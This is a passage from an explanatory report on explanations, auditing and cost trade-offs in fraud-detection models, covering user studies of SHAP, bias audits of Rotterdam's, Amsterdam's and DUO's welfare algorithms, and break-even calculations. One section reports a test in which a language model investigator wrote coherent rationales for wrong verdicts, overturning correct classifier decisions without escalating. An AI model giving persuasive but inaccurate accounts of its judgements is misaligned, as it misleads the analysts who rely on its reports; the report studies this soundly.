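Both experiments used a random forest, so they don't show whether explanations of a boosted ensemble would help more. The 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and her colleagues, which is also from Feedzai, took its scores from either logistic regression or LightGBM, a boosted ensemble. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. One dataset contained real card payments, and the others covered subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw either the four most important features with short written reasons or no explanation.

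None of the eight versions of Shapley values significantly improved accuracy, but three raised people's odds of reporting higher confidence by 49 to 58 percent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it. People found the explanations clearest when the version treated every feature as independent, which is unrealistic but perhaps easier to follow. Common technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which versions people would find clear, so a bank can't use them in place of a test with its own staff.

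Similarly, the earlier study *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) found no significant difference in how well domain experts judged alerts with and without SHAP. The model's score remained one of the experts' main sources of evidence.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can't add information, because it is calculated from the payment's features and the score. A perfect decision-maker who had both would gain nothing from it. Real analysts can't take in 112 features in a minute, so they can still gain, but only if the explanation helps them use the data better than they would alone. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

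Some studies did find that explanations help. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that pointed people to the relevant features of network intrusion alerts raised their accuracy from 65.4 to 86.5 percent and cut the time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. However, the percentages imply only 52 judgements per condition, and a version of the tool that gave guidance repeatedly did not improve accuracy. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports better results when factory workers and radiologists saw a heatmap of the image as well as a score. A radiologist can check at a glance whether the highlighted spot is a lesion, but a fraud analyst who reads "amount: +6.5" can confirm only the amount, not whether it should add 6.5 points to the score.

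No published experiment seems to have shown professional fraud analysts a rule or the path through a shallow tree and measured their decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares if-then rules with SHAP charts, but it is a general study of how people use AI advice. The claim that readable rules help analysts therefore rests mostly on plausibility.

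It is fairly plausible that a tree's reasons would help analysts. In interviews after the second experiment, the three analysts asked for reasons they could check against the rest of the data, and for how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments. A tree's leaf provides both, with two conditions to check and a record of 60 frauds in 400 payments. But a bank could add a similar record to an ensemble's explanation by counting how many past alerts with the same main reasons turned out to be fraud. Guo's argument also applies to a tree's paths, because they too are calculated from the features.

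### When a language model writes the reasons

Some banks might prefer to have a language model investigate each alert and write up the reasons. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested this on PaySim, a set of 6.4 million simulated mobile payments that includes 8,213 frauds.

Before the test, Sharma had to fix the data. An XGBoost model reached an average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, of 0.998, which is suspiciously high. Because of a quirk in the simulator, the change in the sender's balance matched the amount almost exactly in 99 percent of the frauds, compared with 21 percent of legitimate payments. Removing the feature that measured the mismatch was not enough, because the trees could reconstruct it from the balances and the amount. After Sharma removed the sender's balances as well, average precision fell to 0.768. Reasons help a model's builders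 find problems like this. In a shallow tree, a suspicious balance condition would probably appear in the first few questions. With an ensemble, a builder could look for it in the TreeSHAP values, but the credit might be spread across several balance features.

The investigator was Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with the five largest SHAP values, the links between accounts, and the distance to similar past cases. It then had to give a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate, with a written rationale. Sharma chose 60 cases in which the classifier was unsure, half of them fraudulent. The language model was right in 39 cases, or 65.0 percent. A rule that called a case fraud when the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right in 43, or 71.7 percent.

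The classifier and the language model disagreed in eight cases, and in six of those the language model replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. It wrote a coherent rationale each time. In one case, a fraudulent cash withdrawal of 411,566.70 in PaySim's simulated currency, the classifier gave a fraud probability of 0.677. The language model called the score the strongest evidence and noted that nine different senders had paid into the receiving account. It still concluded that the transaction was legitimate, because the nearest legitimate past case was more similar than the nearest fraudulent one. All eight disagreements followed this pattern, and the language model never chose to escalate.

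Sixty cases are too few to show that the language model was worse. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29 percent of the time. Sharma tested one model with one prompt, and newer models may weigh the evidence better. All of the evidence also came from the same data that the classifier used, so there was little new for the language model to find. Still, the test shows that a persuasive rationale can accompany a wrong verdict. If a language model writes the case notes, the bank should compare its verdicts with the classifier's score and send disagreements to an analyst. Sharma tried a similar rule that escalated disagreements only when the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It escalated two of the errors and no correct decisions, but Sharma devised it after seeing the same 60 cases.

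### Testing reasons at the bank

The invented bank should first check whether its reasons are stable, which takes no analyst time. It can calculate the main reason for each of the month's 1,170 alerts using two different comparison groups, then recalculate it after small changes to the payment. If the main reason often changes, analysts and customers shouldn't rely on it. The bank can also change the feature that the explanation names and see whether the ensemble's score falls.

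The bank can then test whether the reasons help analysts. One group of alerts would come with only the score, another with the score and TreeSHAP reasons, and a third with the score and the path through the shallow tree, for payments that the tree also flags. A fourth group with randomly chosen features would show whether any benefit comes from the content of the reasons or just from having something to read. The bank should mix the groups in random order, so that practice doesn't favour the later ones, and measure regret with its own costs, along with review time and escalations. The analysts' opinions are worth collecting but can't replace these measures, since in the second experiment participants' confidence rose when their results didn't.

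The test needs more cases than the published studies had. The bank needs about 390 frauds per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of frauds that analysts recognise. Its alerts contain 180 frauds a month, so filling even two groups would take more than four months. Using old alerts with known outcomes would be quicker. At 15 percent fraud, each group needs 2,600 alerts, which would take about 43 hours to review at a minute each. The bank could detect a ten-second difference in review time much sooner.

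The bank may also need different explanations for different readers. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) consider an XGBoost system that has 200 milliseconds to decide on each card payment. They recommend TreeSHAP for every payment, since it takes less than 50 milliseconds. They would reserve counterfactuals for disputed payments and those under review, and give auditors a set of extracted rules each week. They rated the methods themselves and tested none on users, so their ranking is only a starting point.

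If TreeSHAP reasons slow analysts down without improving decisions, the bank still has to produce reasons for customers and case files where the law requires them. It could keep the reasons off the analyst's main screen and let analysts open them when a case is unclear.

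## Audit the model for errors and unequal treatment

A model can stop honest young customers four times as often as honest older ones even when each alert has a sensible reason. Auditors have to look at thousands of cases together to find such faults. The invented bank can do this in seven steps, from listing the model's inputs to keeping a log of changes. A shallow tree makes some of these steps quicker, but several need only access to the model and its data.

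### List the inputs

The auditors start by listing every input with its source and meaning. They mark characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as gender and ethnic origin, and inputs that could stand in for them, such as a postcode.

Deleting the protected characteristics isn't enough to make a model fair. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) trained a second model on several public datasets and could predict gender or race from the remaining inputs. Removing gender and race had not made the original models fairer. The bank can run the same check if it knows the protected characteristic for at least a sample of customers. If the second model does no better than chance, the remaining inputs reveal little about that characteristic.

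Checking whether inputs stand in for group membership takes less time with a decision tree. A full tree of depth 3 has seven splits, so it uses at most seven inputs, while an ensemble may use all the available ones. The tree's inputs still need this check. For example, recent migrants may pay new payees more often than other customers do, and nobody could learn that from reading the tree.

### Check the labels

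A model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. The auditors should find out what counted as fraud, who decided, and why each case was checked. Suppose 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, both among customers with foreign accounts and among those without. If staff checked customers with foreign accounts more closely and found 80 percent of the fraud in that group, but only 40 percent in the other, the recorded fraud rates would be 0.8 and 0.4 percent. A model fitted to these records would treat customers with foreign accounts as twice as risky.

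The best remedy is to investigate some cases at random, whatever their score. This is expensive for a bank, because 1,000 random payments would contain only about ten frauds. It is more practical for a welfare agency if a fifth of its cases contain an error.

A decision tree makes auditing a little easier, because the number of past cases in each leaf is easy to print beside the rule, and a reviewer will notice a leaf with very few. Rules learned from wrong labels, however, look as tidy as rules learned from correct ones.

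### Read the rules or test the scores

Auditors can read every rule in a decision tree and ask a fraud expert to defend it, but with an ensemble they have to feed it test cases and study the scores. Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well this approach works in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained logistic regressions, explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks on data from a stroke trial and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value.

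A script that could only query the model for predictions found all 24 planted faults. It searched for groups whose scores differed from what their separate characteristics implied, checked that known risk factors raised the average score, and looked for jumps in the score as it varied one input at a time. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, had the same access and found the fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on a logistic regression with the smallest reversal as the planted fault, even though logistic regression is the simplest of the four model types.

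The faults were large, and Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing which kinds they had planted. The language model's instructions also described those kinds, so the test doesn't show whether either method would find something unexpected. The language model also reported many trivial problems. It averaged 19 reports per run for boosted trees and 22.5 for EBMs, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed their test, mostly because the jump was real but small. The bank would therefore need a program to check each reported problem before a person reads it.

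A fraud team can write a similar script based on what it knows about fraud. For example, an unfamiliar phone should never lower the fraud score, and adding one euro to a payment should rarely change it much. Writing the script takes longer than reading a one-page tree, but the team can rerun it after every model update.

### Compare error rates by group

Next, the auditors compare the model's mistakes across groups of customers. Suppose customers under 25 make 10,000 of the invented bank's 100,000 monthly payments, including 200 of the 1,000 frauds. The model flags 354 of their payments, of which 60 are fraudulent, and 816 payments by older customers, of which 120 are fraudulent.

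| Measure | Calculation | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Alerts ÷ all payments | 3.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| False positive rate | False alerts ÷ legitimate payments | 3.0 percent | 0.8 percent |
| False discovery rate | False alerts ÷ alerts | 83 percent | 85 percent |
| False positive share | False alerts ÷ all payments | 2.9 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Recall | Frauds flagged ÷ all frauds | 30 percent | 15 percent |

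The model treats the two groups about equally when judged by the false discovery rate. An analyst who opens an alert is slightly more likely to find fraud if the customer is young. But an honest payment by a young customer is nearly four times as likely to be stopped. The false positive rate usually better measures the burden on honest people, though part of the gap reflects the higher fraud rate among young customers, 2 percent against 0.9 percent. The auditors should report several measures and let the bank justify the differences.

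Auditors should also report how uncertain the figures are. With 200 frauds, a measured recall of 30 percent means the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 37 percent.

The audit requires outcomes, including some for cases the model didn't flag, and information about who belongs to which group. The model doesn't have to be readable. Banks usually know their customers' ages but often not their ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act allows some use of this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though lawyers still disagree about how the two laws fit together.

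### Change one attribute at a time

A difference between groups may come from the attribute or from other inputs correlated with it. To separate them, the auditors make two copies of July's payments, set every customer's age to 22 in one and 45 in the other, and score both. If the model flags 1.3 percent of payments in the first copy and 1.1 percent in the second, age alone explains little of the gap between 3.5 and 0.9 percent, and the auditors should look at inputs such as the age of the account.

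Some fields have to change together, since a 22-year-old can't have held an account for 30 years. Even with care, the copies will contain some unlikely customers, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The test also can't detect unequal treatment that comes through fields that stand in for the changed one. If age isn't an input, changing it has no effect on any score, even if the model treats young people unequally.

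Auditors can easily check a decision tree for direct effects of age by reading its questions. If no question mentions age, age has no direct effect. If one does, they can see which payments would end up in a different leaf if the age were different. For an ensemble, they have to change the age in realistic data and compare the model's outputs, which requires only the data and the model file.

### Check the threshold and log every change

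The auditors then recalculate recall and the false positive rate for each group, using recent cases and the threshold in use. They should ask what data the bank used to set the threshold. If half of the cases in that data were fraudulent, the scores will be far too high for ordinary payments. The auditors can list the results for every possible threshold of a small tree, which has only a few, and plot a curve for an ensemble, which has thousands.

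The log should record each version of the model with its training data, random seed, inputs, threshold, approver and results on these tests. The bank can compare two versions of a tree by reading two pages side by side. For an ensemble, it can score a fixed set of test cases with both versions and examine those whose outcome changed. The set should include cases from groups that did badly in earlier audits.

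### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a boosted ensemble to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which had 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. The city treated the top tenth of scores as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. Some only had to send documents, while investigators searched the homes of others. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

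Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, asked governments across Europe for the code, model and training data of their fraud-detection systems. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over this much, and it took nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the code behind charts it sent.

About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, had found that using language to select people as high risk was indirect discrimination by origin.

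The labels were also poor because "fraud" included honest mistakes. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample, because many had come to the city's attention through tips or investigations of particular groups. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score. If half of those 52 people had broken a rule, the true rate for their age group could have been anywhere from 36 to 64 percent.

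Rotterdam's own tests showed that the model was only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. If that figure applies to the people it selected, about 32 in 100 investigations would have found a problem, compared with 21 in 100 random ones. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's ROC curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Finding this weakness did not require inspecting any of the model's trees.

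The reporters then altered attributes in copies of the training data and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the top tenth:

| Attribute changed | Effect on scores or flags |
|---|---|
| Poor instead of good Dutch | About 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Woman instead of man | About 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Age | Average score varied from 0.45 to 0.56, highest for the young |

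Comparing the actual groups gave different results from changing one characteristic at a time. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone moved it by almost 0.02, so other characteristics had offset part of the effect. Parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing everyone's record to that of a parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Running only one of the two tests would have given a misleading picture of both groups.

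Changing one attribute at a time also misses the effects of combined traits. When the reporters combined several traits to describe a migrant mother, her chance of being flagged was more than five times that of someone with the opposite traits. To build realistic profiles, they had to account for more than 130 dependencies between fields, such as that between being a parent and the number of children. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

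The tests show that the model gave some groups higher scores. They don't show whether it was wrong about those groups more often, because the city withheld the outcomes needed to calculate error rates by group. They also cover only the version in use in 2020 and 2021, and the city retrained the model every year.

Rotterdam had written a script to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city confirmed that it never used the script. It later found bias in its own assessments and changed the choice of inputs four times. It suspended the model in 2021, before the reporters published their results, and accepted their overall findings.

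### What a simpler model would have changed in Rotterdam

A shallow tree fitted to the same data would probably have asked about age near the top, and a reviewer might have questioned it sooner. But much of what went wrong had little to do with reading the model. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, used a method from safety engineering to examine the whole process around Rotterdam's model. The four researchers, all at Delft University of Technology, identified five hazards:

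- The data were of poor quality.
- Staff could not properly interpret or challenge the model's results.
- Recipients were not told that a model had selected them.
- Recipients had reasons not to complain, so complaints could come too late.
- The model could pick the same people repeatedly, even after an investigation had cleared them.

Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that explanation tools could reasonably reduce only two of these hazards, apparently the ones about interpreting results and making complaints. An interpretable model would not have removed them all either. The researchers argue that most people could not follow even a logistic regression with 315 inputs. Some of the counterfactual explanations they generated for the ensemble changed as many as 70 inputs, too many for any recipient to act on.

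The analysis depends on their judgement and on public documents, because the city declined an interview. Other analysts might draw up a different list. Their point about scale is also weaker if the simpler model is a tree with seven questions. Even with a tree, the city could still have investigated recipients without telling them why, and could still have investigated the same person twice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

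Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. The model was an EBM, which adds up one readable curve per feature. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. It gave journalists the code and documentation soon after they asked.

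According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, then called for an end to the project. The committee argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Investigators checked the cases it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

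| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0 percent | 34.6 percent |
| False positive rate | 43.9 percent | 25.9 percent |
| False discovery rate | 33.3 percent | 39.6 percent |
| False positive share | 17.7 percent | 13.7 percent |

The false positive rate was much higher for non-Dutch applicants, but flags on them were more often correct. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants needed investigation, according to the city's staff.

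When those shares differ, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure. Suppose that in both groups it found half of the cases that needed investigation and 35 percent of its flags were wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 299 and wrongly flag 161 of the 403 who didn't need investigation, a false positive rate of 40 percent. For Dutch applicants, the rate would be 24 percent. Much of the gap in the table could exist even if the model's flags were equally reliable for both groups. That doesn't excuse the gap, because the staff who judged that more non-Dutch applicants needed investigation may have been biased themselves.

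Those shares are also far higher than in ordinary work, where caseworkers flagged around 7 percent of people. The test cases probably weren't typical, so the exact rates may not apply to all applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would face unnecessary investigations equally. It reweighted the training data, giving people with Western nationalities more weight and people with non-Western nationalities less among past cases that had needed investigation, and doing the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared.

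However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between parents and other applicants. The city hadn't tested for differences by parenthood. An audit after a correction therefore has to repeat the comparison for every group, including those the correction wasn't meant to help.

### The pilot and the reversed bias

In 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national database, dates it from April to July. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men, reversing the first version's biases. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were no more likely than the caseworkers' to be correct.

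The high number of flags probably came from the threshold of 0.56, which would have been easy to raise. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation. If only about 7 percent of new applicants needed it, and the two kinds of case otherwise looked the same as in training, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent chance of needing investigation.

The reporters didn't find the cause of the reversal, though chance may have contributed. Suppose half the applicants were women and half were men, and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. That is a 22 percent difference, but a gap at least that large would occur about 9 percent of the time even if the model treated both sexes equally. The city would have needed a longer pilot to be sure, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months.

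In November 2023, the city stopped using the model. It estimated that the project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for a contract with Deloitte. Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Few institutions test their existing process this way, but without such a test an auditor can't tell whether a biased model is worse than the process it would replace.

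The records were imperfect even in such an open project. When the reporters asked for new calculations, the city could not reproduce its split of training and test data. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treated most groups more equally than staff did and was better at choosing cases, although the pilot had contradicted both.

### A readable table that discriminated for a decade

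An even simpler system had a worse record. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, used a score to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score depended only on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address, so anyone at the agency could have read the whole system in a few minutes. Vocational students, younger students, and those living near their parents got higher scores.

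The Dutch student finance agency DUO used an algorithm to give fraud risk scores to more than 350,000 students. The algorithm's indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In 2024, the government apologised for the discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

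The rules didn't mention migration, so an auditor couldn't find the problem by reading them. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined how an auditor might find it without data on individuals' origins. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters to find groups that the system flags at unusual rates, then tests the differences on data it has set aside. In the 2014 data, it found three clusters. DUO's score put 50 percent of the students in one cluster in the high-risk categories, compared with 19 and 3 percent in the others.

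Holstege and colleagues then used totals from the national statistics office to estimate the share of students with a non-European migration background in each cluster. It was 41 percent in the most heavily flagged cluster, and 17 and 10 percent in the others. The clustering didn't prove discrimination, but it identified a group to investigate. A bank that doesn't record its customers' origin could use the same method on its false alerts, then compare the worst-affected cluster with public statistics on the areas where those customers live.

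In all three Dutch cases, the evidence came from access to the system and data on the people it scored. Neither a table with three inputs nor an EBM with 15 prevented unequal treatment. Readability may still have shortened the search, since the Amsterdam reporters had 15 features to examine, while those in Rotterdam had 315 and could not test every combination. But the cities' willingness to cooperate made the biggest difference in time. Amsterdam supplied its material immediately, and the analysis took eight months.

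### Whether people find errors sooner in simple models

No published experiment seems to have planted the same fault in a shallow tree and a boosted ensemble and timed how long auditors took to find it. The closest studies asked people to spot errors or bias while using a model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, which had two or eight features. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But the model overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people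 who didn't, even though the formula showed the cause.

Too much information seems to have been the problem. When participants were told that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first. The participants were laypeople judging one apartment at a time, so professional auditors who have an afternoon to study a tree may do much better. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that auditors will notice a bad rule just because they can see it. It can ask them to write down what they expect before they see the tree, and give them a list of unusual payments to trace through it.

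*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether people would repay loans on time, using a model deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and a women's college indirectly revealed gender. Charts showing how much each feature counted helped participants notice the bias when the charts showed gender, but not when they showed university. In both cases, the charts made participants follow the model's biased predictions more often. Telling participants about the bias and the link between university and gender helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

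This fits what happened at DUO, where the inputs that caused the problem looked harmless. Auditors should therefore see the results of the group comparison and the check for stand-ins before they read a tree's rules, so they know which conditions to question.

The bank could also run the missing experiment itself. It could plant the same fault, such as a much lower score for payments to new payees at night, in some copies of its tree, its EBM and its ensemble, and leave other copies unchanged to see how often auditors report faults in them. It would give each auditor one model and the testing script, without saying whether the model had a planted fault, and record what they reported and how long they took. With only a handful of auditors the result would be rough, but it would show whether the bank's own staff find faults sooner in the tree.

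## Weigh the accuracy gap against the ability to audit

A bank that has tested both models knows roughly how many more frauds the ensemble catches. It doesn't know how many faults its auditors would find in a tree but miss in the ensemble, because no published experiment seems to have measured that. But it can work out how much harm the tree would have to prevent to make up for the extra fraud it misses, and then judge whether the tree could plausibly prevent that much.

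### The monthly cost of a model

The comparison should include only models that can supply the reasons the law requires. For each one, the bank adds up four costs:

monthly cost = (missed frauds × loss per fraud) + (wrongly flagged customers × cost of each) + (alerts × cost of reviewing one) + expected cost of unnoticed faults

The number of missed frauds comes from the bank's own test. The loss per fraud is the average amount stolen, less what the bank recovers, plus fees and staff time spent on the claim. It should include losses that fall on customers. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on fraudulent transfers in 2024, so a bank that included only its own share would count just 323 euros of the average 2,155-euro fraud. The average can also be misleading if one model catches the large frauds and the other the small ones. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card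 Fraud Detection* therefore uses "dollar recall", the share of the fraudulent money that a model catches. The bank can likewise add up the actual amounts of the frauds each model misses.

The cost of a wrongly flagged customer is harder to estimate. For six months, the bank could track customers whose payments it stopped by mistake and compare their account closures, spending and helpline calls with those of similar customers it left alone. Published figures vary too much to replace this measurement. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* counts a wrongful decline as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, since the customer may leave for good. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for a banking security system, counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, but warns that this is an assumption for the experiment, not an estimate for banks in general. *From Prediction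 to Decision* (2026) sets the cost of a wrong block at a small fixed amount plus 5 percent of the payment. This formula needs a separate rule for refunds, because their amounts are negative. Refunds made up 5.1 percent of the rows in that study's card data and included 1,125 frauds.

Reviews take up analysts' time. In the experiments, professional fraud analysts took about a minute per decision, but a review takes longer if the bank phones the customer.

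The expected cost of unnoticed faults is the number of faults that arise per month, times the damage each does per month, times the number of months before somebody notices. The bank should add the cost of the audits meant to keep those numbers small. Faults already present in the test month have affected the counts of missed frauds and false alerts, so the bank should include only damage that those counts don't include.

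### The break-even point at the invented bank

Suppose the invented bank's rules have a recall of 0.18 and its ensemble 0.25, both at a false positive rate of 1 percent, as in the July test. Suppose also that a missed fraud costs 200 euros, a wrongly flagged customer 50 euros and a ten-minute review 10 euros.

| Cost per month | Rules | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | 820 × 200 = 164,000 | 750 × 200 = 150,000 |
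| Wrongly flagged customers | 990 × 50 = 49,500 | 990 × 50 = 49,500 |
| Reviews | 1,170 × 10 = 11,700 | 1,240 × 10 = 12,400 |
| Total before unnoticed faults | 225,200 | 211,900 |

The ensemble catches 70 more frauds a month than the tree, worth 14,000 euros. If each wrongly flagged customer costs the bank 50 euros, better auditing of the tree's rules would have to prevent 280 wrongful flags a month to break even, or 266 after subtracting the cost of the ensemble's 70 extra reviews. Either number is more than a quarter of the bank's false alerts.

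Whether auditing could do that depends on how faults arise. Suppose a fault appears every two years and wrongly flags 400 extra customers a month, costing 20,000 euros a month. If staff find it after one month in the rules and after six in the ensemble, the expected cost is about 800 euros a month for the rules and 5,000 for the ensemble. The difference is less than a third of the ensemble's advantage. The rules would cost less overall only if the fault cost more than about 64,000 euros a month, which would take nearly 1,300 extra wrongful flags. False alerts would then more than double, and staff would probably notice that quickly without reading either model.

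The more dangerous faults leave the totals unchanged. If the model starts flagging more young customers and fewer old ones, the bank still has 990 false alerts, and the cost in the formula doesn't rise. But stopping one customer five times probably does more harm than stopping five customers once each, and unequal treatment can be illegal. The bank should therefore assign a higher cost to repeated flags and treat unlawful discrimination as a reason to withdraw a model, whatever the total.

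### When the alerts cost more than they save

The table also shows that the bank flags too many payments at these prices. If it raised no alerts, it would lose 200,000 euros a month to fraud, which is less than either model's total. An alert is worth raising only if the probability of fraud is above 24 percent, but the riskiest leaf of the shallow tree has a fraud rate of 15 percent. If the loss per fraud were more than 340 euros, both models' alerts would save more than they cost. Between about 248 and 340 euros, only the ensemble's would.

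The same problem can arise in real systems. At the threshold chosen in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, the model caught 1,141 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 payments. If each wrongful flag costs 13 times as much as a missed fraud, the 190 wrongful flags cost more than twice what the 1,141 catches save. The researchers acknowledge that their limit on false alarms and their cost function lead to different thresholds.

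A bank can avoid this by deriving the threshold from the costs. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. It investigates an order if the probability of fraud exceeds

(v × m + c + f) ÷ (v × (m + d) + f)

where v is the price, m the profit margin, c the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, and d the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent. With a margin of 10 percent, a loss of 90 percent, 10 euros per investigation and 50 euros of annoyance, the threshold is 47 percent for an order of 100 euros, 20 percent for 500 euros and 13 percent for 2,000 euros. Butler and colleagues considered simply multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, but rejected this because nearly every expensive order would then go to an investigator, including the honest ones.

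The bank should repeat the comparison with each model at the threshold that costs the bank least. This probably favours the ensemble, because the tree gives the same probability to all 400 payments in its top leaf and can't separate out those with a fraud risk above 24 percent. The comparison needs accurate probabilities, so a bank that trained either model with class weights must correct the scores first.

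### Changing the assumptions

The break-even number equals the number of extra frauds caught times the loss per fraud, divided by the cost of a wrongful flag. The next table leaves out review time and keeps the cost of a wrongful flag at 50 euros. In the last column, fraud is a tenth as common, so the ensemble catches only seven more frauds a month than the tree.

| Loss per fraud | Value of 70 extra frauds | Wrongful flags to prevent, 1,000 frauds a month | Wrongful flags to prevent, 100 frauds a month |
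|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 3,500 euros | 70 | 7 |
| 200 euros | 14,000 euros | 280 | 28 |
| 500 euros | 35,000 euros | 700 | 70 |
| 2,155 euros | 150,850 euros | 3,017 | 302 |

At the bank's current fraud rate and a loss of 2,155 euros per fraud, the rules can't make up the ensemble's advantage even by preventing all 990 wrongful flags. If fraud is rarer and each one loses 200 euros, they need to prevent only 28 of about 1,000 wrongful flags. The ensemble's advantage is then worth 1,400 euros a month, enough to pay for about 23 hours of staff time at 60 euros an hour. Testing the ensemble and maintaining its explanations could easily take longer.

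Changing the cost of a wrongful flag has an even larger effect. If a wrongful flag costs 13 times as much as a missed fraud, the rules are justified if they prevent six wrongful flags a month. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a wrongful flag, they must prevent 3,500 a month.

The accuracy gap is also uncertain. The July test gave a range of 48 to 92 extra frauds, for a break-even number between 192 and 368 wrongful flags. With a tenth as much fraud in the same proportions, the range would be about 0 to 14 extra frauds, and the break-even number 0 to 56. One month's test would then be too small to justify choosing the ensemble.

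Rare fraud doesn't always favour the rules, however. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank that uses XGBoost to score 4.2 million card payments a day, of which 0.08 percent are fraudulent. The model's recall is 0.83 and its precision is 0.71, which implies about 3,360 frauds and 1,140 false alerts a day. A model with a recall seven points lower would miss 235 more frauds a day, a loss of 47,000 euros at 200 euros each. To make up for that at 50 euros per false alert, it would have to avoid 940 of the 1,140 false alerts. The number of false alerts per fraud matters more than the fraud rate, and this bank has few false alerts to avoid because its false positive rate is only about 0.03 percent.

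### Rudin's argument that there is little to weigh

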